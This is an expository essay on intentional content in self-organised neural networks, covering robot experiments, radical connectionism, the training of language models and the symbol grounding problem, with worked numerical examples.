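# Intentional content in self-organised neural networks

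## Content, representation and whose meaning it is

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for aboutness. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, introduce the term by contrasting a belief, which can be about icebergs, with an iceberg, which is not about anything. The word has no special link with intending to do things. The philosopher Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, treats intentions as one kind of mental state that is about something, along with beliefs and judgements. He also finds aboutness outside the mind, in a name, in the blue stripe that marks a river on a map, and in the needle of a petrol gauge.

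During training, a neural network forms internal states that no programmer wrote. Researchers often describe these states as representing things in the world, such as an edge in an image or a wall ahead. Philosophers, roboticists and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true and, where they are, whether the meaning belongs to the network or only to the people who train and study it.

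### A robot in a room

*A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) describes a simple case in which a wheeled robot moves about a room with boxes on the floor and pictures on the walls. Its infrared sensors respond to light reflected by nearby solid objects, and a trained neural network links them to the motors that turn its two wheels. When the robot nears a box or a wall, the sensor readings rise and the network drives the wheels at different speeds, so the robot turns away. The turn changes the sensor readings, which gives the network new input, and the cycle repeats. The pictures have no effect on this process because the infrared sensors respond to them as they do to the rest of the wall.

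We naturally say that boxes and walls mean "obstacle" to this robot and that pictures mean nothing to it. Ziemke and Sharkey also talk this way, but they warn that the wording does not settle whether robots have meanings of their own. When a box is near, a pattern of activity arises in the network. What makes that pattern mean "obstacle", and for whom?

To answer, one has to know what such a pattern is. The robot's network is of the kind called connectionist: many simple units, with connections between them. Each unit holds a number, its activation. Input units take their activations from the sensors and output units drive the motors. Between them lie one or more layers of hidden units, which have no direct contact with either. Every connection has a weight, which is also a number. A unit multiplies each activation that reaches it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, and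 applies a fixed rule, the activation function, to the sum:

$$a_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\right)$$

Here $a_j$ is the receiving unit's activation, each $a_i$ is a sending unit's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between them, and $f$ is the activation function.

For example, if a box stands ahead and to the left of the robot, the left sensor might read 0.9 and the right sensor 0.2. A hidden unit with a weight of 2 from the left sensor and −1 from the right then has a sum of 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6. The activation function leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's activation is also 1.6. The unit connects to the left motor with a weight of 0.5 and to the right motor with a weight of −0.5, and both motors otherwise run at a steady speed of 1. The left wheel therefore runs at 1.8 and the right at 0.2, which turns the robot right, away from the box. If the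 box were on the other side, the hidden unit's sum would be negative and its activation zero, so another unit would have to steer the robot away. A real network works on the same principle but spreads the job over many hidden units.

Weights such as the 2 and the −1 are set through training rather than by hand. In supervised learning, the simplest kind of training, a trainer gives the network inputs along with the correct outputs, and a learning rule gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the correct ones. The trainer specifies what the wheels should do, but what the hidden units should do to produce that behaviour is, as Ziemke and Sharkey put it, up to the network's self-organisation. Self-organisation here means that ordered internal states form through the system's own dynamics and interactions, without anyone specifying those states. How much the trainer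 still determines varies between training methods.

### Vehicles, contents and mistakes

The hidden unit's activation of 1.6 is a vehicle, a physical or computational state that may carry a meaning. Its content, if it has any, is what it is about, perhaps that there is an obstacle on the left. On a map, the vehicle is blue ink and the content is that a river runs here. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* treats only the vehicle as a cause, and says that a state has content just in case it represents things to be a certain way. A state with content therefore has a condition under which it represents accurately.

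Her illustration is an adding machine. Its physical states cause one another in an orderly way, and two mappings let us treat this as arithmetic. The first specifies which states count as numerals, and the second assigns numbers to them. The machine would go through the same states in the same order if nobody had assigned any numbers, so the second mapping needs its own justification. The same applies to describing the robot's states as being about obstacles, since the sums above explain every turn of its wheels without using the word "obstacle".

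Intentional content here means content that a state can be right or wrong about. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation II*, gives the example of the judgement that the sun is bright. Its content, that the sun is bright, can be true or false. A state misrepresents when it is false or inaccurate but still has its content. For example, a belief that there is milk in the fridge is still about milk when the fridge is empty.

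Suppose the robot is on an empty floor and strong sunlight hits its left sensor. The hidden unit goes to 1.6 and the robot swerves, although there is no obstacle. The state could mean "obstacle on the left", in which case it is false, or "a lot of infrared on the left", in which case it is true and the swerve is merely useless. The robot's path is the same under both interpretations.

A thing has derived intentionality when its content comes from its makers or interpreters. The liquid in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature whether or not anyone looks, but a certain height means twenty degrees only because the manufacturer added a scale. Original intentionality is content that a state has without anyone's interpretation; in Speaks's definition, no other intentional phenomenon explains it. Beliefs are the standard example. A hiker's map is about the river only if someone can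 read it that way, but her belief that the river lies to the north needs no reader. Dennett and Haugeland dispute this distinction and think it more promising to deny that mental representations have any specially original intentionality.

Tree rings also show why it matters who or what uses a state. The number of rings in a stump correlates with the tree's age, so a forester who counts them can learn the age, or get it wrong if droughts and fires have left fewer rings than years. But Martínez (2025) observes in *Mental Representation* that nothing in the tree uses the rings. They therefore lack content for the system, which is content that matters to the system's own operation and success as well as to someone who describes it.

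That lack is easy to overlook in a living thing. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, imagines an observer who finds that certain activity in a frog's visual system matches certain patterns of light, and concludes that the activity encodes them. The frog may well represent something, but the observer is the one who noticed the match and treated it as a code. The frog has no knowledge of the match or of light patterns. The same mistake is easy to make with the robot's hidden unit, since anyone who measures it can find that it goes with boxes on the left. Unlike the tree, though, the robot has motors that respond to the state. How much that difference matters is one of the main points in dispute.

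### Three questions that come apart

"Does the network represent the box?" runs together several questions, and people who seem to disagree may be answering different ones:

1. Does the state have content at all, or does it only go along with something in the world?
2. If it has content, is the content there for the system?
3. Does it matter how the state arose?

Whether a state has content is worth asking separately from whether it correlates with something. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) clarify how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists use the word "representation". In the loosest usage, which is common in machine learning, any state that depends statistically on something represents it. A network's hidden layers then represent its input, and a person's heart rate represents her excitement. Many people who study minds find this usage too broad.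 They can accept that a fast pulse correlates with excitement and still deny that it is *about* excitement. Similarly, people can agree that the robot's hidden unit correlates strongly with nearby boxes and still disagree about whether it has content.

A state can have content for a system's users without having content for the system itself. Dennett and Haugeland give the example of an American soft-drink machine with a device that accepts quarters. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a certain physical state, which its owners take to mean that a genuine quarter has arrived. A metal slug of the right size and weight can produce the same state, and that counts as a mistake. Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where standard vending machines could not distinguish quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from US quarters. Both coins still produce the same state, but now the balboa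 is the right coin and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. What counts as a mistake has changed with the machine's users, although nothing inside the machine has changed, so on the usual reading the state has content for them and none for the machine.

Swampman is the classic thought experiment about the origin of content. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who has no past. Theories that derive content from a history of evolution or learning imply that the duplicate's states are about nothing, or that he has no mental states except perhaps raw feelings. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which the author's colleagues gave this as their most important reason for rejecting such theories.

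Neural networks make the case less fanciful. An engineer can copy the trained robot's weights into a new one, and both robots will then turn away from the same boxes in the same way, though only the first learned to. Anyone who thinks that learning confers content has to say whether the new robot inherits that content.

The reverse combination is also possible. Baker and colleagues point out that a state may carry relevant information in a form that would be easy to extract, and the system may still not use it. Suppose training leaves the robot with a hidden unit that tracks the size of a box but whose outgoing weights are all zero. The unit's response is as self-organised as anything in the network, yet it has no effect on what the robot does. Self-organisation explains how a state arose, but it takes a further argument to establish whether the state has content for the system.

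Bickhard defines representational content as whatever makes a representation of a dog a representation of a dog and not of something else, and he sets consciousness aside as a further matter. Content and consciousness do seem to occur separately in ordinary cases. A map is about a city but is not conscious. Many philosophers have also held that an itch or a pain is felt without being about anything, although Speaks sets out the reply that a pain is about the part of the body where it seems to be. Some theorists nevertheless hold that only a conscious being can have original intentionality.

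### What an account of content has to manage

An account of content should explain what makes a state mean one thing and not another. Egan lists widely accepted requirements for such an account. The three most important are that it must allow for misrepresentation, assign a definite content, and explain meaning without presupposing it.

It is hard for a theory of content to leave room for error. Martínez illustrates this with a toy theory, which nobody has held, that a state means whatever causes it. A red wall in normal light and a white wall under a hidden red bulb can produce the same visual state. On this theory, the state means "red wall, or white wall in red light", so it is true in both cases. Likewise, the robot's state would mean "box or sunlight", so its swerve on the empty floor would not be a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the "or".

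Accounts of content based on information face the same difficulty as those based on causes. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the image entering her eyes. At first she reaches to the left for things on her right, and it is natural to say that her visual system misrepresents where they are. Yet her visual states carry exactly as much information about the scene as before. So the amount of information cannot distinguish a correct state from a mistaken one.

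The demand for a definite content arises because every state could represent several things. According to Egan, different theorists have proposed that the state behind a frog's strike at a passing fly represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. The same is true of the robot's hidden unit. Suppose it reaches 1.6 beside a wooden box, in sunlight on an empty floor, and beside a thin curtain that the robot could have driven through.

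| If the state means… | Wooden box | Sunlight | Thin curtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| something here would block the robot | true | false | false |
| a surface is close | true | false | true |
| infrared is strong at the sensor | true | true | true |

The vehicle is the same in all nine cells. Until something selects a row, there is no fact about which occasions were errors, which is why Egan treats definite content and the possibility of error as connected. The state might also be closer to a command, "turn right", than to a report, a possibility the table does not cover. Martínez notes that commands can also go wrong, when it would be better not to obey them, but they are neither true nor false.

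Bickhard uses Morse code to illustrate the reason for the ban on borrowed meaning. Three dots stand for the letter S because people who already know the letter have agreed that they do. A code can rest on another code, and that one on a third. But if every representation were a code, the lowest level would have nothing from which to take its content, so the levels above it would have no content either. At some point an account has to explain content in terms that do not already involve meaning, so it cannot rely on a designer, user or scientist to supply that meaning.

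A theory's reliance on an outside interpreter can be hard to spot. Tree rings give the right age if the climate was normal, but someone has to say what counts as normal. Martínez argues that when scientists decide this kind of thing, the theory describes what a state represents for scientists. Similarly, in the robot example, Ziemke and Sharkey arrive at the meaning "obstacle" by supposing that the robot's goal is to keep moving without collisions. If a robot with the same sensors had the job of finding boxes and pushing them into a corner, a box at close range would be what it was looking for. The goal therefore fixes part of the content. If the goal comes only from the engineer who chose the training task, so does that part of the meaning, and an account on which the meaning is the robot's own needs another source for the goal.

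## Self-organisation in neural networks and what the designer still supplies

The robot's hidden unit came to respond to boxes on the left through training, without anyone deciding that it should. Some researchers have argued that states which arise this way have a meaning of their own. Judging this argument requires knowing how much of a trained network self-organisation explains and how much people still decide.

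### Order and meaning

Rocha, in *Selected Self-Organization and Evolutionary Constructivism*, defines self-organisation as the process by which a system of many components tends towards a particular state, a cycle of states or a small region of its possible states, without external interference. Such a state, cycle or region is an attractor. Rocha adds that the system should reach this order from random initial conditions, because if the order arose only from a specially chosen initial state, whoever chose that state would have supplied the order.

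A neural network can self-organise on two timescales. With its weights fixed, its activations may settle into a stable pattern after each input. More slowly, during training, the weights also change from random values to ones that make particular units respond to particular inputs. The robot's hidden unit got its weights of 2 and −1 through training.

It is unclear what the "self" in "self-organisation" refers to. Backpropagation, the usual learning algorithm for networks with hidden layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error at the output and adjusts the weight accordingly. The algorithm is not part of the network, so Rocha does not count the network as autonomous, although he allows that one could argue that the network and its algorithm together are.

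He also separates order from meaning, using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid and keep their shape. People have designed a computer inside the game in which streams of gliders carry bits of information. But a glider is a bit only when something uses it to stand for something else, and neither the game's rules nor the glider's stability is enough to make it one.

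### What people specify in each kind of training

In self-supervised learning, people choose only which part of the data the network should predict from the rest. The data already contain the correct outputs, which people would have to provide in supervised learning. In *Emergent Control and Planning in an Autonomous Vehicle*, Meeden, McGraw and Blank trained a toy car to keep moving without hitting walls. Some of their networks had extra outputs for predicting the next sensor readings, and nobody had to write the correct answers because the car received them a moment later. These networks were punished on 13.75% of their moves on average, compared with 21.88% for networks that made no predictions.

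In unsupervised learning, the network is given no correct outputs, and a rule changes its weights in response to the inputs. In reinforcement learning, the network receives rewards or punishments for what it does. Evolutionary methods start with a population of networks, score each one, and copy the better ones with small random changes, over many generations. Ziemke and Sharkey describe evolution as a way to further reduce the designer's role in the learning process, because its feedback only evaluates the networks and does not specify what they should do.

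| Method | What people specify | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | the correct output for each input | what the hidden units do |
| Self-supervised | which part of the data to predict | which regularities the hidden units pick up |
| Unsupervised | the rule for changing weights | how the inputs fall into groups |
| Reinforcement | what earns reward or punishment | which actions to take, and when |
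| Evolutionary | how to score and vary the networks | the actions, and often the wiring as well |

Evolution may need the least instruction from people, but an evolved network typically does not learn while it is in use. The order builds up across the population, through copying and selection outside any single network. A network can therefore depend little on a designer's plan without having organised itself, so methods that need less instruction do not necessarily involve more self-organisation.

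### A self-organising map worked by hand

The self-organising map, which the Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s, is an unsupervised method simple enough to work through on paper. Each unit has one weight for each input. When an input arrives, the unit whose weights are closest to it wins and moves part of the way towards it:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(x - w)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w$ is the winner's weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, the fraction of the gap between $w$ and $x$ that each update closes.

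Suppose we connect two such units to one of the robot's infrared sensors. Their weights start at 0.2 and 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.5. The first reading is 0.3, which is 0.1 away from the first unit and 0.5 away from the second. The first unit wins and moves to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, while the second stays where it is. The robot drives on, and five more readings come in:

| Reading | Winner | First unit | Second unit |
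|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | first | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | second | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | first | 0.225 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | second | 0.225 | 0.825 |
| 0.25 | first | 0.2375 | 0.825 |
| 0.9 | second | 0.2375 | 0.8625 |

The three low readings average 0.25 and the three high ones about 0.87, and each unit now sits close to one of those averages. Since infrared readings rise as a surface gets nearer, we can call the first unit "far" and the second "near". Nobody labelled a single reading. (In practice the learning rate shrinks during training, because otherwise every new reading would drag the winner halfway towards it.)

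The starting weights were rather convenient, so Rocha's condition is worth checking. If the units start at 0.5 and 0.6, the same six readings take them to 0.275 and about 0.84, which is much the same result. If we swap the original starting weights, the units also swap roles, so nobody chose which of them would become "near".

A full map has many units in a row or grid, and the winner's neighbours also move, but by a smaller fraction of their distance to the input. With three units at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the reading of 0.3 might move the first to 0.25 and the middle one to 0.45. As a result, neighbouring units come to respond to similar inputs, which is why the network is called a map.

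Some of our decisions affected the outcome. We used two units, so the readings fell into two groups. A single unit would have swung between high and low readings and distinguished nothing. We also named the units. A matt black box reflects little infrared, so even at close range it might give a reading of 0.3, and the "far" unit would win. That is an error if the unit means "far" but not if it means "weak reflection". Nothing in the map favours either interpretation, because a unit's winning has no further effect. The units have sorted the readings, but, like the gliders, they do not stand for anything until something uses them.

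### Experiments with robots and simulated agents

In a robot, internal states do have effects, because they help to turn the wheels. Meeden (1996), in *An incremental approach to developing intelligent neural network controllers for robots*, used a toy car 23 centimetres long, with touch sensors on its bumpers and two light sensors. It drove around a box of about 1.2 by 0.6 metres with a light in one corner. The car had to keep moving, stay off the walls, and alternately approach the light until the light reading reached a maximum and retreat until it reached a minimum. Its network had five hidden units, which received their own previous activations along with the new sensor readings. This feedback makes the network recurrent and gives it a short-term memory.

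In the basic version, an extra input indicated whether the current goal was to seek or avoid the light. Meeden then repeated the experiment with this input fixed at zero. The same light reading now required opposite actions at different times, and the network could select the right one only by using its memory of earlier events. Ziemke and Sharkey report that it formed a purely internal representation of its current goal in the hidden units. Cars without the goal input performed worse than those with it, whether Meeden trained them by reinforcement or by evolution, although the drop was slightly smaller for the evolved cars.

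No one wrote that goal state into the network, but Meeden defined the two goals. During a seeking phase, the car was punished whenever the light reading failed to rise, so the rewards followed her schedule even when the input contained no information about it.

In an earlier experiment, Meeden and colleagues recorded the hidden activations of a trained network over 5,000 moves and found that the activations followed different paths when the car was seeking the light and when it was avoiding it. Within each mode, the researchers could also distinguish turning round from driving towards or away from the light. However, the experimenters gave the network its goal as an input, so the separation may partly reflect that signal.

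The training setup did not determine which driving strategy a network learned. Meeden trained ten networks by reinforcement with the goal input, and nine learned the task. Five drove in semi-circles, forward and left towards the light and backward and left away from it. The other four turned by combining a backward and a forward movement. All nine had the same body, room, rewards and learning rule, and differed only in their random starting weights and in chance events during training.

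Ziemke and Sharkey describe an experiment (Ziemke 1999) in which a small wheeled robot had to approach objects inside a circle and avoid identical objects outside it. The robot could sense the circle's line as it crossed, but not which side it was on. One part of its network turned sensor readings into motor commands, and another part could change the first part's weights from moment to moment. The robot learned to respond to the same reading by approaching an object inside the circle and avoiding one outside it. Ziemke and Sharkey say that the robot gives the same stimulus different meanings. If they are right, the meaning of a reading depends on the rest of the network's state as well as on the reading.

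Harvey and Husbands argue that designing control systems by hand is likely to become prohibitively difficult as behaviour gets more complex, and propose artificial evolution as an automatic design process. In an experiment by Husbands and colleagues (1998), which Ziemke and Sharkey also recount, a robot with a camera had to approach a white paper triangle on a wall and avoid rectangles. Evolution shaped both the network's wiring and which camera pixels it used. The successful networks were small, with complicated internal feedback, and often used only two pixels.

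Two pixels might be enough to find the triangle. As a robot turns, a vertical edge crosses an upper and a lower pixel at the same time, whereas a sloping edge reaches one before the other. A robot that relied on this difference would find the triangle without detecting that it had three sides. The network's behaviour in that room would fit the content "sloping edge" as well as "triangle", although an observer who knew only the task would probably say that it represents triangles.

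Cangelosi and Parisi (1998), as summarised by Ziemke and Sharkey, simulated agents that moved about a world of edible and poisonous mushrooms and could emit signals that other agents received as input. An agent approaching a mushroom needed another agent to indicate whether the mushroom was edible. After 1,000 generations of evolution, the agents had a simple system of signals for approaching and avoiding mushrooms. The experimenters did not assign the signals, but they built a world in which signalling was useful.

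Ziemke and Sharkey contrast this kind of signal with a vocabulary that Steels and Vogt's robots developed in 1997. When two of those robots met, they focused on the same object and agreed on a word for it. The robots used these words only for labelling, whereas a mushroom signal affects what the receiving agent does next.

### The argument from radical connectionism

Dorffner and Prem (1993), in *Connectionism, Symbol Grounding, and Autonomous Agents*, turned the idea behind such experiments into an argument about meaning. They called their position "radical" connectionism because it takes the connectionists' reliance on learning as far as it will go. The argument has four steps:

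1. A network can acquire knowledge by adapting to a stream of inputs, so its maker does not have to design that knowledge.
2. The maker's concepts can still get in through the inputs and outputs, if the maker decides what each of them stands for.
3. If the inputs are purely sensory signals and the outputs purely motor signals, the maker does not have to decide this.
4. The concepts that the network then forms are its own, and their meaning no longer depends on the designer's concepts.

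For the first step, they point to the many small networks with hidden layers that have acquired behaviour nobody programmed. The second step is a criticism of their fellow connectionists. One example is NETtalk, which Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained to pronounce written English. Its inputs stood for letters and its outputs for speech sounds, both human classifications. In *Connectionist explanation*, Verschure analysed NETtalk and related models and concluded that they still depend completely on a symbolic level of description. He also doubts that learning is enough to remove a designer's categories. If a knowledge engineer has fixed the basic terms a system uses to describe its world, the system may learn a great deal but will still sort things into the same classes.

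Sensors and motors are supposed to avoid this. An infrared reading rises when more infrared comes back, and a motor signal turns a wheel, without anyone consulting a code. Dorffner and Prem call such signals "immediately grounded". Wheeler makes a similar contrast in *For Whom the Bell Tolls?*. In standard networks, he says, the designer uses an existing theory of the problem to fix what the inputs and outputs mean. In an evolved robot, the sensor and motor connections have no such interpretation, and researchers can interpret the internal states only afterwards.

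Dorffner and Prem admit that a designer still has to wire the network so that it organises itself in some ways more readily than others. They compare this wiring to the innate structures that evolution gives an animal, and concede that finding the right wiring might be harder than designing an agent explicitly.

They also do not claim that concepts require a personal history. They accept that a copy of a whole agent, including its sensors, its concepts and the connections between them, would work without having had any of the original's experiences. Concepts copied on their own would lose some or all of their function. Learning matters in their account because it is the only way they know to build those connections, apart from extensive trial and error.

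The first three steps give good reason to think that a network's concepts, if it has any, did not come from the designer. But a state may have no borrowed content because it has no content at all. For example, the earlier hidden unit that tracked the size of a box without affecting the wheels met the conditions of all three steps. Dorffner and Prem define concepts as mental states that result from categorisation, so they need a way to tell which results of categorisation are mental states. The two-unit map also categorises its readings, but few people would say that it has a concept of nearness.

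The phrase "the system's own" is similarly ambiguous. A state can be a network's own in the sense that it arose there and nowhere else, but a crack in a wall is the wall's own in that sense too. The argument depends on a stronger sense, in which the state has content for the system itself.

### What people still choose

Meeden's car is close to what Dorffner and Prem had in mind, but according to Meeden the designer still determines the network's layout and parameters, the method of adaptation, how inputs and outputs represent things, the robot's body, and its environment. We can add the objective and the decision to stop. These choices do not all have the same effect on content.

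A network's sensors and body limit what it can distinguish. The robot in the room, for instance, cannot have a state about the pictures on the wall. But this limit does not determine which of the remaining distinctions the network makes, and animals also have sense organs they did not choose.

A network's architecture determines what it can retain. After training, a network without feedback always gives the same output for the same input, so it could not have solved Meeden's task without the goal input. Meeden included feedback, which made an internal goal state possible, but she left it to training to produce one.

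The learning rule can shape the weights in ways that have nothing to do with the room. When the car was punished, Meeden's rule trained the network towards the opposite setting of every output. That makes sense for steering, since the opposite of left is right. But the opposite of turning the driving motor on was standing still, which was also punished. The networks developed a large positive bias, a constant added to the unit's sum, which kept the motor running. Nobody programmed that bias, but it would be strange to say that it is about anything in the car's surroundings.

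The data, or a robot's environment, determine which regularities there are to find. Meeden trained her networks in a simulator with random noise added to the car's heading, position and light readings. Once transferred to the real car, the networks always did better than in the simulator, probably because of the added noise.

The objective comes closest to supplying content, because it determines what counts as doing well. For her evolved networks, Meeden set a reward of 50 points for reaching a light goal and 5 for following the light correctly, with penalties of 1 for following it wrongly, 2 for touching a wall and 4 for standing still. She describes the task as seeking and avoiding a light, but the scoring checked whether the sum of two sensor readings had gone up or down, and had no term for a lamp or a corner. Her concept of the light guided her choice of objective but did not become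 part of the car, which gives Dorffner and Prem some support. However, Meeden decided that a higher reading was good in one phase and bad in the next. Whether that makes the resulting function borrowed depends on one's theory of function.

Finally, the designer decides when to stop training and which networks to keep. Meeden stopped training a network when no more than 35% of its last 5,000 actions had been punished. She excluded from her analysis networks that failed to reach a reasonable level within a fixed limit. The goal-directed states in her results therefore come from networks that had passed a test she set.

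Designers can hand some of these choices to an automatic process. In the triangle experiment, evolution selected the pixels, and Cliff and Miller (1996) evolved simulated agents' eyes together with their networks. More then depends on the score used to choose which agents to copy. Ziemke and Sharkey stress how much such robots organise for themselves, but still conclude that a human designer determines, starts and evaluates the process. They also argue that the robots have no needs of their own for the process to serve.

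Human influence on a network does not by itself make the network's content borrowed. Evolution gave animals their senses, the basic wiring of their brains and their rewards, and we do not usually conclude that a frog's states have no content for the frog. A designer's choice casts doubt on whether the content is the network's own when it puts the designer's categories into the system, as labelled outputs do, or when success and failure matter only to the designer. Giving a robot's network sensory input and motor output addresses the problem of labelled outputs, but it does not show that success matters to the robot.

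### Do evolved controllers represent anything?

Wheeler raises the more basic doubt that an evolved network may have no representations at all. Dorffner and Prem assume that a self-organised network contains concepts and ask whose they are.

On his view, an internal state counts as a representation only if it can recur and be recognised as the same state, and if some identifiable part of the system detects and uses it. Standard networks fit this description fairly well, because they settle into a stable pattern that a later stage can read. Wheeler expects networks with noise, time delays and unrestricted feedback to behave differently when they control a robot in changing surroundings. Yamauchi and Beer evolved networks of this type and found that they spent most of their time moving towards attractors and produced the right behaviour while doing so. If the parts of a network continuously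 influence one another, it may also be misleading to describe one part as sending a message and another as reading it.

Wheeler's main example is a controller that Husbands, Harvey and Cliff evolved for a simulated robot, which had to find the centre of a round arena with a black wall and stay there. The researchers removed the network's redundant connections, traced how visual signals affected the motors, and combined this with a plot of what the robot would see from each position. From this they correctly predicted that the robot would reach the centre from any starting point. They then lowered the wall from 15 units to 5 and predicted two stable patterns of behaviour, both successful, which tests confirmed. They explained the robot's behaviour by the interaction between network and arena, without referring to any internal state that stood for the centre.

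The example shows that successful, apparently purposeful behaviour does not establish that a system contains a representation. But the example suits Wheeler's argument, because the robot can always respond to what it currently sees. Meeden's car without the goal input and Ziemke's robot at the circle had to respond differently to the same reading, so something inside them had to carry over from the past. This does not prove that they had representations either. A heating system with a winter switch also responds differently to the same temperature, depending on how someone set the switch last autumn, and one can explain what the switch does without saying that it represents winter. To settle the question for a particular network, researchers would have to find the state that carries over and show how the rest of the network uses it. Wheeler does not rule out that some revised notion of representation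 would then apply.

### What remains in the training of language models

Today's language models are much larger than these networks, but people's choices enter their training at the same points. A model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Developers first train it by self-supervised learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then usually train it further with supervised learning on example answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human judges or automatic checks rate highly. They do not specify at any stage what the hidden units should do.

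Developers still choose the token vocabulary, the architecture, the learning rule, the texts and their proportions, the objectives, when to stop training, and which trained version to release. Next-token prediction does not specify what the model should represent, so it constrains the model's representations less than NETtalk's labelled speech sounds did. The rewards used later in training are more specific because they depend on what developers consider a good answer.

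The larger difference from the robots is in the inputs and outputs. Dorffner and Prem's third step requires purely sensory and motor signals, and text is neither. People wrote it, and the word "box" had a meaning for them before any model was trained on it. Models that also process images or control robots come closer to meeting this requirement, though their training commonly includes a lot of text too. A model trained only on text may still have content of its own, but radical connectionism gives no reason to think so. Anyone who thinks it does has to explain how its states could be about boxes without relying on readers who already know what the word means.

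## Grounding: connecting internal states to the world without an interpreter

The word "box" has a meaning because people use it, and most symbols in computers also get their meaning from people. An internal state is grounded if its connection to what it is about does not rely on an outside interpreter. Philosophers first looked for such a connection in programs that manipulate symbols, but much the same difficulty arises for neural networks.

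### The Chinese Room and the Chinese dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a list of English rules for handling Chinese characters. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in strings of characters, and he follows the rules for characters of those shapes to choose which strings to pass back. The replies make sense to the people outside, who read Chinese, so they conclude that the room understands Chinese. But Searle has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, and he has not understood a word. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He later argued that even a program's syntax depends on an observer. Moisl, in *Intrinsic Lexical Intentionality and the Mathematics of Homomorphism*, says that a computer understands what it is doing no better than a vending machine does.

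One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the whole room understands Chinese, although the man inside does not. Another is that the room lacks only eyes and ears, so we should put the program in a robot. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, summarises the answer to both: the whole system does not understand Chinese either, and cameras and microphones would supply "just more Chinese". The man would receive the camera's signals as more marks on paper and would handle them by shape, like the rest.

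The man's failure to understand Chinese is rather weak evidence that the robot as a whole does not understand it, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese either. But this does not show that sensors are enough. Van Hateren (2015), in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, also holds that a state is not about the surroundings merely because it is causally connected to them.

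Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, turned Searle's argument into a question about how symbols could get their meaning. Suppose you have to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every word you look up leads only to more words. If you already spoke another language, you might eventually work out the meanings, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by using what you know about languages and the world. You could not do this if Chinese were to be your first language, and Harnad thinks a program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. He adds that the whole of Chinese literature would not help, a claim that now bears on language models trained only on text.

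### Harnad's proposal

In 1990, the usual answer was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the program to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of explaining cognition. He proposed starting from the senses and building up to symbols.

His example is the word "horse". A horse casts many different shapes on the retina, and the system keeps copies of them, which Harnad calls iconic representations. By comparing copies, it can tell how similar two views are. That does not tell it which views are of horses, so it also needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from donkeys, stones and everything else it might confuse them with. Harnad suggests that a connectionist network could learn these features from examples and feedback. The system then attaches the name "horse"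 to the category. If it has learned "stripes" in the same way, it can combine the two:

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had never seen a zebra could now recognise one. The new word inherits its grounding from the old ones.

Taddeo and Floridi's *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* describes how Cangelosi, Harnad and others tried to ground symbols in a small neural network. It had 49 input units for a simulated retina, six for words, and five hidden units. The network learned to sort circles, ellipses, squares and rectangles, and then to name them. Finally, it learned statements that combined those names with new words, such as that a square is symmetric.

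Harnad does not think the lower levels have meaning by themselves. An icon of a horse no more means a horse than a camera's image does, and even the categories are only an "inert taxonomy" until the system can combine their names into statements. By this standard, the robot's hidden unit has no meaning, however well it responds to boxes. Harnad lists escaping the symbol grounding problem as an advantage of networks, but they escape it because they have no symbols to ground, which does not support the view that a network's states are already about something.

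### Why networks face the problem too

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad aimed the grounding problem only at symbolic AI, while Searle's criticism also covers networks. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have since extended the problem to other kinds of representation.

If an engineer programs a robot by hand and names a variable OBSTACLE_LEFT, the variable is about obstacles because she was thinking of obstacles when she named it. The program is connected to the world only through her thoughts, and it would run exactly as before if she renamed the variable X17. Dorffner and Prem make the related point that designers who program concepts by hand tend to build in their own grounding, drawn from their own experience, even though the agent's senses may be nothing like theirs.

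A trained network has no variable names, but its internal states can still depend on an interpreter for their connection to the world. The robot's hidden unit reached 1.6 because its inputs were 0.9 and 0.2. It would also have reached 1.6 if someone had typed in those numbers or attached thermometers that happened to produce them. When a network reads its inputs from a file, as NETtalk did, its activations may be connected to the world only through whoever prepared the file.

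Infrared sensors give a network a direct connection to the world. Christiansen and Chater nevertheless argued in 1992 that any content we ascribe to a network will always depend on our interpretation of it. Taddeo and Floridi endorse this passage. Refuting the claim requires explaining what the direct connection contributes.

### Starting without any meanings

Taddeo and Floridi set a strict standard for answers, which they call the zero semantical commitment condition ("semantical" here means "to do with meaning"). An artificial agent has to develop meanings for its symbols from scratch:

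- Its makers may not build in any meanings beforehand.
- Nobody who already understands the symbols may supply their meanings from outside.

The agent may have sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, as long as none of these already involves meaning.

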